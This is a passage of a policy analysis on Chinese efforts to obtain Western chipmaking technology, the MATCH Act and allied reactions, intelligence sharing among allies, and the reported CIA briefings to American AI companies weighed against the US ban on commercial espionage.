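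The team included recently retired, Chinese-born ASML engineers, who worked under false names with matching identity cards. China's recruitment drive, which began in 2019, offered experts signing bonuses starting at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit, Lin Nan, had led ASML's work on light sources. Lin's team in Shanghai then filed eight light-source patents in 18 months. Open-source analysts could have found those patents, and a Chinese optics institute's online offer of "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers, but they would have had trouble finding the machine that way.

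Two ASML employees in the Netherlands said that Huawei's recruiters had been approaching them since at least 2020. European privacy law limits how far ASML can track former employees, and confidentiality agreements are hard to enforce in China. In 2019 ASML won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer, who declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing with state support.

The team also salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand, sometimes through intermediaries who hid the final buyer. The prototype used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to one of the two people and another source. ASML has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China, so the rule that Washington pushed hardest for has held. But the rule did not cover retired engineers' knowledge, and it did little to stop the team from getting used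 parts. The optics were the main weakness, because the researchers struggled to obtain mirrors comparable to those that Germany's Zeiss makes for ASML.

### The MATCH Act

In October 2025, the House Select Committee on the CCP reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in 2024 on chipmaking equipment from five American, Dutch and Japanese manufacturers. It said, as American toolmakers had long complained, that differences between national rules let foreign suppliers make sales their American competitors could not.

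A bipartisan group of senators introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 (Chen, *US bid to extend China tech curbs ‘comes at allies’ expense’*, 2026). It would give the US government 150 days to judge whether allies had adopted comparable controls on selling and servicing chipmaking equipment (Xinhua, *Roundup*, 2026). If they had not, the Commerce Department would have to extend American controls to their equipment. Quell notes that the bill would also stop ASML from servicing machines that Chinese customers already own. That would hurt Chinese factories quickly but also remove the Western engineers who know most about what happens inside them.

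Much of the reporting on Europe's reaction comes from Chinese state media, which have an interest in quarrels between allies, though they mostly quote Reuters, Bloomberg and POLITICO. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament on 26 November that the proposed US restrictions went "far, far too far". *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026) reports that if the bill becomes law, the Dutch government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures with the EU. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November.

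Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) reports that the EU's trade chief, Maroš Šefčovič, said controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". He also said Europe's controls work and there is no leakage. That may be true of new machines, but it is hard to reconcile with a prototype that former ASML engineers built from second-hand ASML parts.

On the morning of 8 December, IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) suggested that the MATCH Act might be delayed. The final text of the annual defence bill came out that evening with the act included, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of other outlets' reports.

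Washington has tried to restrict allied companies' exports before. In June 1982 Reagan extended American sanctions on the Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy resisted, and France ordered a local subsidiary of an American company to ship its compressors. Reagan lifted the sanctions that November. Mitterrand had shared the Farewell papers a year before this dispute, so even excellent shared intelligence did not make the allies accept American control over their own companies.

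The Dutch case since 2023 is more encouraging for Washington. The United States imposed its rules on two older ASML models in October 2023, and 11 months later the Dutch government adopted the same licensing requirement. But those rules covered only two models, while the MATCH Act could, according to Sjoerdsma, end ASML's business in China altogether.

### Warnings to companies

The best-known standing channel for sharing intelligence is the Five Eyes alliance. In October 2023 the heads of its domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time, in Silicon Valley, and warned that China was stealing secrets in artificial intelligence, biology and computing. Shedd (2026) reminded Congress of this warning in *Statement for the Record*. The agencies also published five principles for technology companies, on knowing the threats and securing a firm's working environment,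 products, partnerships and growth. A year later they issued more detailed guidance for start-ups and investors.

This advice exposes no sources because it contains almost no intelligence. A founder learns to check who is behind an investor, but not which investor to refuse. National services sometimes disclose more. Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's MI5, said in 2023 that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online. A Dutch intelligence report of April 2025 warned that China was recruiting Western scientists and employees of high-tech companies, according to Reuters.

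The most useful warnings contain technical evidence. In February 2024 the Dutch services published details of Chinese spy software they had found on a small research network at their defence ministry. Other organisations could then look for it, and by June the Dutch had found that the hackers had broken into at least 20,000 devices worldwide. Publishing the details made it harder for the Dutch to watch the hackers unnoticed, but it put no human source at risk.

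Five Eyes is poorly suited to lithography controls because its members do not include the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, where the essential firms are, or Taiwan and South Korea, where most of the leading chip factories are. Washington has to deal with all of them through separate arrangements.

### Section 619 of S. 4615

Section 619 of the Senate's intelligence bill would strengthen some of these arrangements. The text approved by the Senate Intelligence Committee calls intelligence cooperation with Indo-Pacific allies a "priority national security investment" and defines cooperation as collecting, analysing, producing and distributing intelligence. The Director of National Intelligence would have to work with the Five Eyes members to improve the intelligence side of America's alliances with Australia, Japan, New Zealand, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand, and cooperation with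 partners such as India and Vietnam. The bill would also encourage cooperation with Taiwan, as far as American law and policy allow.

Its priorities are mostly military, including crisis warning, tracking ships and aircraft, joint planning and exercises, and two three-way groups, one linking the United States and Japan with South Korea and the other linking them with the Philippines. The section mentions supply chains only in connection with threats to shipping, and does not mention AI, chips or technology transfer. The Director could still use it to ask Tokyo how Nikon and Canon parts reached Shenzhen. But the section sets no deadline, provides no money and requires no report, so Congress would have little way to know whether anyone had asked. It also leaves out Europe, where ASML and Zeiss are based.

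Under Section 621, the Director would have 48 hours to tell the intelligence committees about a decision to restrict intelligence for Israel, Ukraine, Taiwan or any other country the President names. The administration had paused intelligence for Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Japan and South Korea are not on the list, so Washington could cut back sharing with either without this notice.

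### Reasons to hold back

An ally's networks may be insecure. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that the NSA had discovered Chinese military hackers deep inside Japan's classified defence systems in 2020. Anything Washington had sent to those systems might have reached Beijing. The NSA warned Tokyo, so the alliance also helped to repair the damage. Japan has since passed a law, in force from May 2025, that extends security clearances to economic secrets and to company employees. That should make it easier to show a toolmaker why it must refuse an order.

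Allies may suspect that American intelligence serves American business. James Woolsey, a former CIA director, wrote in 2000 that the United States did spy on European companies, but to catch them paying bribes and not to pass their technology to competitors, an explanation that reassured few Europeans. The MATCH Act has revived the suspicion because its supporters want both to stop Chinese chipmaking and to end a disadvantage for American toolmakers. American officials can answer it best with evidence that a Dutch analyst can check independently, such as a serial number on a seized part. Sharing only their conclusions would protect sources better, but allies would have to trust them more.

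Trust among allies appears to have declined. In October 2025 the heads of the two Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they sometimes no longer shared information with the Americans. They said they were watching for the political use of intelligence and for human rights violations, and were working more closely with other European services. The next month CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes that it considered illegal. According to CBS News, in July 2025 the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, barred American agencies from sharing material on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks, even with the other Five Eyes members.

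None of these reports concerns Chinese technology, and intelligence services often keep cooperating on one subject while they quarrel over another. But the Dutch chiefs described a general caution, and their services are the best placed to notice when Huawei's recruiters approach ASML's engineers. If Congress overrides the Dutch government on ASML's sales, those services will have another reason to keep what they learn within Europe.

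## The CIA's briefings for American AI companies

The Washington Post reported on 8 December 2026 that the CIA was giving American AI companies "some top-secret intelligence and analysis" on China's AI work to help them stay ahead. Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes two paragraphs of the story, including the Post's statement that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy" against giving foreign trade secrets to American companies for commercial advantage.

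### What officials have disclosed

The Post relied on US officials, and the CIA declined to comment. The Express Tribune's *CIA shares secret intelligence on China’s AI efforts with US tech firms* (2026), the Turkish news agency Anadolu's summary of the Post story, adds that the CIA has set up a unit to handle the sharing. The officials linked the change to concern that China had used its spies to get American technology for Chinese companies.

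The summary names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI as companies reportedly involved, but says the Post could not establish which companies take part or how much they receive. The list is probably best read as the leading American developers, any of which may be getting briefings, though nobody has publicly confirmed that any of them is.

The CIA had hinted at a change three months earlier, on 8 September, when deputy director Michael Ellis said the United States was spying on China more broadly. Three other agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models the same day. According to China Military's *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026), a hostile commentary from Chinese state media, Ellis reasoned that the competition with China is economic, so information held by Chinese AI, chip and biotechnology companies can count as intelligence. CNA's *China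 slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the remarks raised tensions before a planned meeting of the two countries' leaders.

Ellis was talking about whom the CIA spies on, while the Post's story is about who gets the intelligence. These are separate decisions, because the CIA could steal a Chinese company's plans and show them only to the President.

China responded to the story the next day. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, expressed serious concern and said that stealing other countries' commercial secrets undermined fair competition, according to Global Times' *China expresses serious concern over CIA aid to US AI firms* (2026). Mao's statement goes further than the published evidence, because the paragraphs that Political Wire quotes describe briefings on China's AI work but don't mention the CIA giving anyone a particular trade secret.

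### The rule against spying for business

American agencies have long collected economic secrets for officials but have refused to collect them for companies. Stansfield Turner, President Jimmy Carter's CIA director, asked the agency in the 1970s whether it should do so, and found little support. *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* (Baker, 2025) describes how Turner revived the idea in the 1990s, when the Soviet Union had collapsed and Japanese competitors were threatening American industries. "If we spy for military security, why shouldn't we spy for economic security?" Turner asked.

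Stewart Baker, then the NSA's chief lawyer, heard government lawyers ask in reply which company would get the secrets. They didn't want to explain to an angry member of Congress why they had helped one American company and not its rival. Many intelligence officers also disliked the idea. Robert Gates, a later CIA director, quoted one who was "prepared to give my life for my country, but not for a company".

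President Barack Obama put the custom in writing in January 2014 with Presidential Policy Directive 28, which governed signals intelligence (the interception of communications). It barred agencies from collecting foreign commercial secrets to give "a competitive advantage to U.S. companies and U.S. business sectors commercially". The following year Obama persuaded China and then the G20 group of large economies to condemn hacking for this purpose. Baker writes that neither has renewed the pledge and that there is no evidence that China's economic espionage has declined.

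In October 2022 President Joe Biden replaced most of the directive with Executive Order 14086, which kept the ban. Under the order, agencies may not collect foreign companies' trade secrets or confidential business information in order to help American companies compete. They may still collect such material to protect national security.

The written rule is narrower than the policy the Post described. Both documents cover signals intelligence, so they don't apply to what a human agent tells the CIA. The clauses also restrict the purpose for which an agency collects a secret, but don't cover sharing it later if the agency collected it for another reason. The wider promise not to pass secrets to companies comes from official statements, such as one by James Clapper, then Director of National Intelligence, in September 2013 after Edward Snowden's disclosures about the NSA.

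There are also exceptions. According to Baker, agencies believe they may steal commercial secrets for policymakers, spy on foreign companies to catch them paying bribes or evading sanctions, and share intelligence with companies for any purpose other than commercial advantage.

A government lawyer could therefore defend the CIA's briefings in several ways. The information may have come from human agents, or the CIA may have first collected it for officials. The lawyer could also argue that the briefings serve national security, because the army and the intelligence agencies increasingly depend on commercial AI. This last argument matters most because it could justify almost any help to an AI company. If a better model makes the country safer, sharing any secret that improves the model has a security purpose, and the ban no longer restricts anything in this industry.

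A president can also amend the order without asking Congress, and a Chinese company has no practical way to enforce it in an American court. Some people think the European Union would object to a change, because the order supports an agreement that lets companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States. Baker disagrees, arguing that the EU wanted limits on access to personal data and never negotiated for the ban on commercial spying.

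### Warnings, assessments and trade secrets

The briefings could contain very different kinds of information. The examples in this table are invented.

| Information | Example | What a company could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | A Chinese laboratory controls these 40 customer accounts | Block the accounts and search its records for others |
| Assessment of a rival's progress | A Chinese developer plans to release a model as good as your best one in March | Change its release date, prices or security plans |
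| Trade secret | The exact mixture of data that the developer used to train the model | Copy the mixture |

Hardly anyone objects to warning a company about an attack, because the warning only helps the company keep or recover what it already had and gives it nothing from the foreign rival's work. The policy was meant to prevent the government from passing on trade secrets for American companies to copy.

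It is harder to tell whether the policy allows assessments. They can help a company compete without containing any technical secret, but governments have long told important industries about foreign threats. A briefing on China's AI work, given to keep American companies ahead, sounds most like an assessment, so whether the CIA has broken the policy may depend on how detailed the briefing is.

Even a fairly general assessment can be worth a lot of money if it reveals what didn't work. Suppose a company is considering four new training methods, and a proper trial of each one takes 5,000 chips for two weeks. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour:

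5,000 chips × 24 hours × 14 days × $3 ≈ $5 million

If an official mentions in a briefing that a Chinese laboratory tried two of the methods at large scale and gave up on both, the company can save about $10 million. If it would have run the trials one after another, it also saves four weeks, which matters when estimates put the whole Chinese lag at four to eight months. American law can protect knowledge of failures as a trade secret, so an official who treats this as background may be giving away the most valuable part of the briefing.

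Details of Chinese methods may be worth less to American companies than details of American methods are to Chinese ones, because the American companies are ahead on most tests and Chinese developers publish much of their work. Even DeepSeek, which had to learn how to train on chips with slow links, published much of what it learned. Its secrets include how many chips it has in total and what its unreleased models can do, which an intelligence assessment could cover.

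### Rewriting a secret report for a company

Besides its finding, a raw report from an agent may give the time and place of a conversation, the speaker's job and exact words, and details that only a few people know. Before sharing the finding more widely, an officer removes or blurs whatever could identify the source and writes a new version to go below the tear line. The agency that collected the information normally has to approve the wording.

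Suppose an agent reports that a Chinese laboratory's training run on 12,000 chips in Inner Mongolia failed in its fifth week because of faulty network switches. The CIA might tell American companies only that a Chinese developer has had trouble completing a large training run this year. The laboratory could hardly identify the agent from that sentence, but an American engineer would learn almost nothing from it.

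Warnings can still be useful after officers rewrite them to hide their sources. A company can search its network for connections to a hacker's server without knowing whether the server's address came from an intercepted message or a seized laptop.

Tear lines therefore work well for defence but are a poor way to describe a rival's research. To tell companies anything useful about Chinese research, the CIA probably has to show some of their employees more of the original material, which may be why the Post describes top-secret briefings and not a bulletin.

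Few employees can attend such briefings. Only American citizens can normally hold a security clearance, and more than a third of the leading AI researchers at American institutions earned their first degrees in China. Some have since become citizens, but many of the people best able to judge a report on a Chinese laboratory will not attend. Those who attend cannot tell their colleagues what they heard. An executive who cancels a project because of a briefing has to give some other reason, and the engineers who could have spotted a mistake in the intelligence never see it.

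Each additional reader also increases the risk of a leak. If each person has the same small chance of leaking in a given year, and they act independently:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − chance per person)^(number of people)

If each person briefed has a 1 per cent chance of leaking within a year, briefing four people at each of five companies carries about an 18 per cent chance of a leak. With 50 companies, the chance is about 87 per cent. The 1 per cent is a guess, and careful people may do much better, but the risk grows with the number of people briefed, so an agency would prefer to brief only a few companies. That preference conflicts with treating the whole industry fairly.

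### Section 701 of S. 4615

The intelligence bill that the Senate Intelligence Committee approved in May would create a narrower scheme for sharing secrets with AI companies. The final text of the defence bill may have changed or dropped the scheme.

Section 701 would give the NSA 180 days after the bill becomes law to start a three-year pilot through its AI Security Center. To qualify, a participant would have to be American, develop or run AI models or the infrastructure they need, and supply those services to an intelligence agency or the Pentagon. The text requires a "United States citizen", but it also refers to a participant's employees, so companies could probably qualify too.

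The requirement to be a government supplier would exclude some companies that need help. A start-up with a valuable training method but no government customers could not join, even though Feith had warned that Washington already tends to overlook such companies. A large developer could also lose its place by ending its government contracts.

The pilot would cover intelligence about foreigners exploiting American AI systems. The bill's definition of threat information includes:

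- foreign adversaries' use of American AI for hacking, weapons design, surveillance or propaganda
- signs that someone has broken into an AI system, its training data or its suppliers
- secret or fraudulent access to a model in order to copy its abilities, as in distillation
- sabotage of an AI system or its supply chain
- relevant observations from suppliers and researchers

The NSA would choose companies by criteria that could include their importance to national security, the quality of their computer security, and whether they had employees with clearances or were willing to get more. It could not exclude a company for its political views. It could brief companies individually or in groups.

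Next, the NSA would have to write procedures for rewriting intelligence or lowering its classification. The section suggests tear lines, separate summaries, classified annexes and the use of cleared company employees. It would also require rules for storing the material, and audits to check that companies follow them.

Participants could use the intelligence only to detect, prevent or reduce malicious foreign activity. They would need the NSA's permission to share it with anyone outside the pilot and the intelligence agencies. The section has no penalty of its own for breaking these rules, though ordinary criminal laws on classified information would still apply. At least 90 days before the pilot ends, the NSA would have to report to the intelligence committees on whether sharing had worked and whether the safeguards for sources and privacy were adequate. The main report would be unclassified.

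| | CIA briefings, as reported | Section 701 pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | CIA, through a new unit | NSA, through its AI Security Center |
| Aim | Help American companies keep their lead over China | Protect American AI systems from foreign misuse, theft and sabotage |
| Material | Top-secret intelligence and analysis of China's AI work | Intelligence on threats, rewritten where necessary |
| Participants | Leading AI companies, with no names confirmed | American AI companies and other suppliers to the intelligence agencies or Pentagon |
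| Permitted use | Not public | Defence against malicious foreign activity |
| Length | Not public | Three years |

The section also forbids the NSA to choose participants in a way that gives one of them a competitive advantage over another. This clause protects participating American companies from each other, but not Chinese companies or American ones that fail to qualify. The limit on use is the clause that would keep the pilot from becoming commercial espionage, but it would be hard to enforce. A company that learns how a Chinese laboratory is copying its model also learns which of the model's abilities the laboratory lacks, and its managers can't forget this when they plan their next product.

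If Congress passed section 701 as written, the CIA could probably continue its briefings. The section's limits apply to intelligence shared under the NSA's pilot, and it does not bar other agencies from running their own programs. Congress would have to extend the limits to every agency for them to cover the CIA's new unit.

### What companies give the government

Companies also have information that the agencies want. They can see which customer accounts behave suspiciously, what foreign users ask about weapons, and what their engineers hear from former colleagues in China. The NSA's proposed pilot would collect some of this, because its definition of threat information includes companies' own observations.

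In return, Section 701 would exempt the information companies supply from release under freedom-of-information laws, and companies would keep any legal privilege or trade-secret protection that covers it. The section doesn't protect them from lawsuits by customers. It requires the NSA to consult a civil liberties officer, but it doesn't require companies to remove personal details from what they hand over. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 did require them to remove personal information they knew was unrelated to a threat.

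To make its briefings useful, the CIA would need a different kind of help from companies. Baker argues that spies are poor judges of which secrets matter, and tells a story about the preparations for the first war against Iraq. The agencies had collected a great deal on Iraq's leaders and army, but nobody could tell a general who was about to send tanks across the desert "how deep the sand is", which was all he wanted to know.

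An AI company would have to tell the CIA what it wanted to know, and its questions would reveal its plans. If it asked whether any Chinese laboratory had solved a certain training problem, the CIA would learn that the company hadn't. Officers who brief several competitors could then accidentally pass this information between them. A company might ask vague questions to avoid this, but it would then get less useful answers.

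Two-way sharing can also make weak evidence look stronger, which was already a risk with the distillation charges. If analysts use one company's suspicions in an assessment, a second company briefed on it may mistake the assessment for independent confirmation. Tear lines make this worse because they often remove the source of a claim. The agencies could reduce the risk by marking any finding that rests mainly on reports from companies.

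### The case for sharing

David Cohen, who was CIA deputy director under Obama and Biden, called for a much bigger change two months before the Post's story. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (2026), first published in Foreign Affairs, he accepts that the ban once made sense because government programmes produced most of the technology that mattered for national security, and the United States had more secrets to lose than to gain. Now the country depends on private companies' work in fields such as AI and quantum computing.

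Cohen also points to China's record of espionage. The research institute CSIS counted 224 cases of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of them aimed at commercial technology. This is good evidence that American restraint has not persuaded China to stop, but it doesn't show how much the United States would gain from a programme of its own. The leading country may find little worth copying, even though a country that is behind can save years that way.

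Cohen wants Washington to lift the ban formally, but with limits. The agencies would spy for business only on adversaries such as China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would share the results only in designated fields of advanced technology, according to 凤凰网's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), a Chinese account of a South China Morning Post report. That account noted in late October that the Trump administration had not revoked the ban. If that was still true in December, the CIA had begun its briefings without the formal step Cohen thought necessary. Two days before the Post's story, Rascoe asked Cohen in *Former CIA Deputy Director on acting against state-sponsored economic espionage* (2026) whether the Nvidia scandal had made his proposal more urgent.

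Baker also favours a small experiment. He would start with industries that China has targeted for national security reasons, and require companies to have cleared staff and premises, better computer security with regular audits, and limits on foreign investors. They would also have to be capable of winning in their market, because otherwise the government would be wasting its effort. He expects the first customers to be defence contractors, which already meet many of these conditions, and perhaps some technology companies whose products also have military uses.

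A more modest argument for the briefings is that the leading laboratories make decisions that affect national security, and they may make them badly if they misjudge China. This argument doesn't require stealing anything for companies. Before DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI did not expect its nearest competitor to be Chinese. A company that believes a rival is a month behind may shorten its safety tests. If the real gap is a year, an accurate briefing could remove the reason for hurrying.

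But briefings can also push companies to hurry if they show China is closer than expected, or if officials choose the most alarming evidence. The government's estimates can also be badly wrong. A laboratory that planned around the Commerce Department's 2025 figure for Huawei would have expected the company to ship a quarter of the chips it actually did. Outsiders could criticise that figure because it was public, but only a few cleared employees can challenge a secret one. Much of what companies needed to know about DeepSeek was also public, so the CIA could have warned them in an ordinary memo without exposing a source or raising questions about the ban.

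The case for sharing warnings is the strongest. A laboratory can't defend itself against an intruder it doesn't know about, and the agencies may know months earlier. Section 701 would allow this kind of sharing without changing the rule on commercial advantage.

### Exposed sources, favoured companies and retaliation

Secret briefings endanger the people who supply the information even if nobody leaks them. If an American company suddenly changes direction a few weeks after a private meeting in a Chinese laboratory, China's security service may ask who attended. American AI companies are also obvious targets for Chinese spies, so a report sent to one of them could reach Beijing through a hacked laptop. Linwei Ding copied files from Google for almost a year before the company noticed, and Google has far better security than most start-ups. Keeping the reports in government rooms would remove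 most of the danger from hacking, but a company's change of direction could still expose a source.

Choosing the companies is just as difficult as it was in the 1990s. Baker mentions American companies with influential foreign shareholders, foreign chief executives or close ties to other countries, and small ones that couldn't use what they learned. He expects lobbying to influence the choice if the intelligence is worth having. Cohen's answer is to help a designated field, but someone still has to decide which AI companies are in it. If the five named companies are the ones getting briefings, the CIA is helping the firms that least need it, and their smaller American competitors may fall further behind.

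According to 凤凰网, Peter Chase, a former American diplomat now at the German Marshall Fund, warned that officials with something valuable to give away may become corrupt. This may have happened in China. Baker suspects, though he admits he may be wrong, that Chinese army hackers began selling stolen secrets to the highest bidder, and that Xi Jinping moved the work to the Ministry of State Security partly for this reason. Congress could at least require a record of who received each briefing and why, and bar the officers involved from working at the briefed companies for some years.

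Chase also worries about intellectual property. Companies reveal trade secrets to a government because they trust it to keep them, and he asked who would apply for a patent in a country known for stealing technology. Patents are a poor example because patent offices publish applications anyway. The objection applies better to chip designs in an export licence application, or to an unreleased model that a company submits to the NSA for testing. A foreign company might hesitate to give the US government either, even if the CIA promised to spy only on adversaries.

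American companies would also take on some legal risk. US trade-secret law exempts lawful activity by government bodies, but the exemption doesn't clearly cover a company that uses what the government stole. The victim would seldom find out, and the government could refuse to produce secret evidence, so a successful lawsuit in the United States is unlikely. A Chinese court might be more willing to rule against the company.

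China has other ways to retaliate. After Ellis's remarks, its commerce ministry threatened to take "necessary measures" under laws including the Counter-Espionage Law, according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). In late October the ministry published draft rules to protect Chinese trade secrets from foreigners. Beijing could use such laws to question or detain an American company's staff.

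Some companies have more to lose than others. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so it has little business there for Beijing to punish. Meta earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers, and xAI's founder, Elon Musk, also runs Tesla, which has a large factory in Shanghai. At any of these companies, employees with family in China may face the greatest personal risk. China already spies on these companies and restricts their business there, as supporters of sharing can point out, but receiving secrets from the CIA would make it harder for a company to deny Chinese accusations that it works for American intelligence.

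### The difference from Chinese practice

For years American officials have said that all countries spy, but that China also spies to enrich its companies. The Justice Department used this distinction in May 2014, four months after Obama's directive, when it charged five Chinese army officers with hacking Westinghouse, US Steel and other American targets. If the CIA now gives Chinese companies' secrets to American ones, officials can no longer honestly make that argument.

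In September China's commerce ministry quoted both the 2014 directive and the 2022 order to accuse Washington of breaking its own rules. 凤凰网's *中方正告美方* (2026) carries the full statement. The complaint was premature, because Ellis had spoken only of collecting secrets, which the order permits for national security. The Post's story now gives it more substance.

Cohen and Baker think the United States would lose little. According to Baker, no other country has given up commercial espionage, and people routinely accuse France and Israel of it. He also thinks a rule with so many exceptions never gave Washington much moral authority. Both men are probably right that the distinction has not changed China's behaviour, but it may have done more to persuade juries and allies. Prosecutors still ask juries to convict people of economic espionage, and American diplomats still ask allies to limit their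 companies' sales because of Chinese theft. Some of those allies already suspect that American intelligence serves American business.

How much the CIA's briefings still differ from stealing a design and handing it to a competitor depends on what the agency has told the companies. If it has given them warnings and general assessments, the difference is still clear. The congressional intelligence committees are in the best position to check. They could compare the briefings with the original reports and, without exposing a source, give a public yes or no on whether any briefing contained a foreign company's trade secrets.
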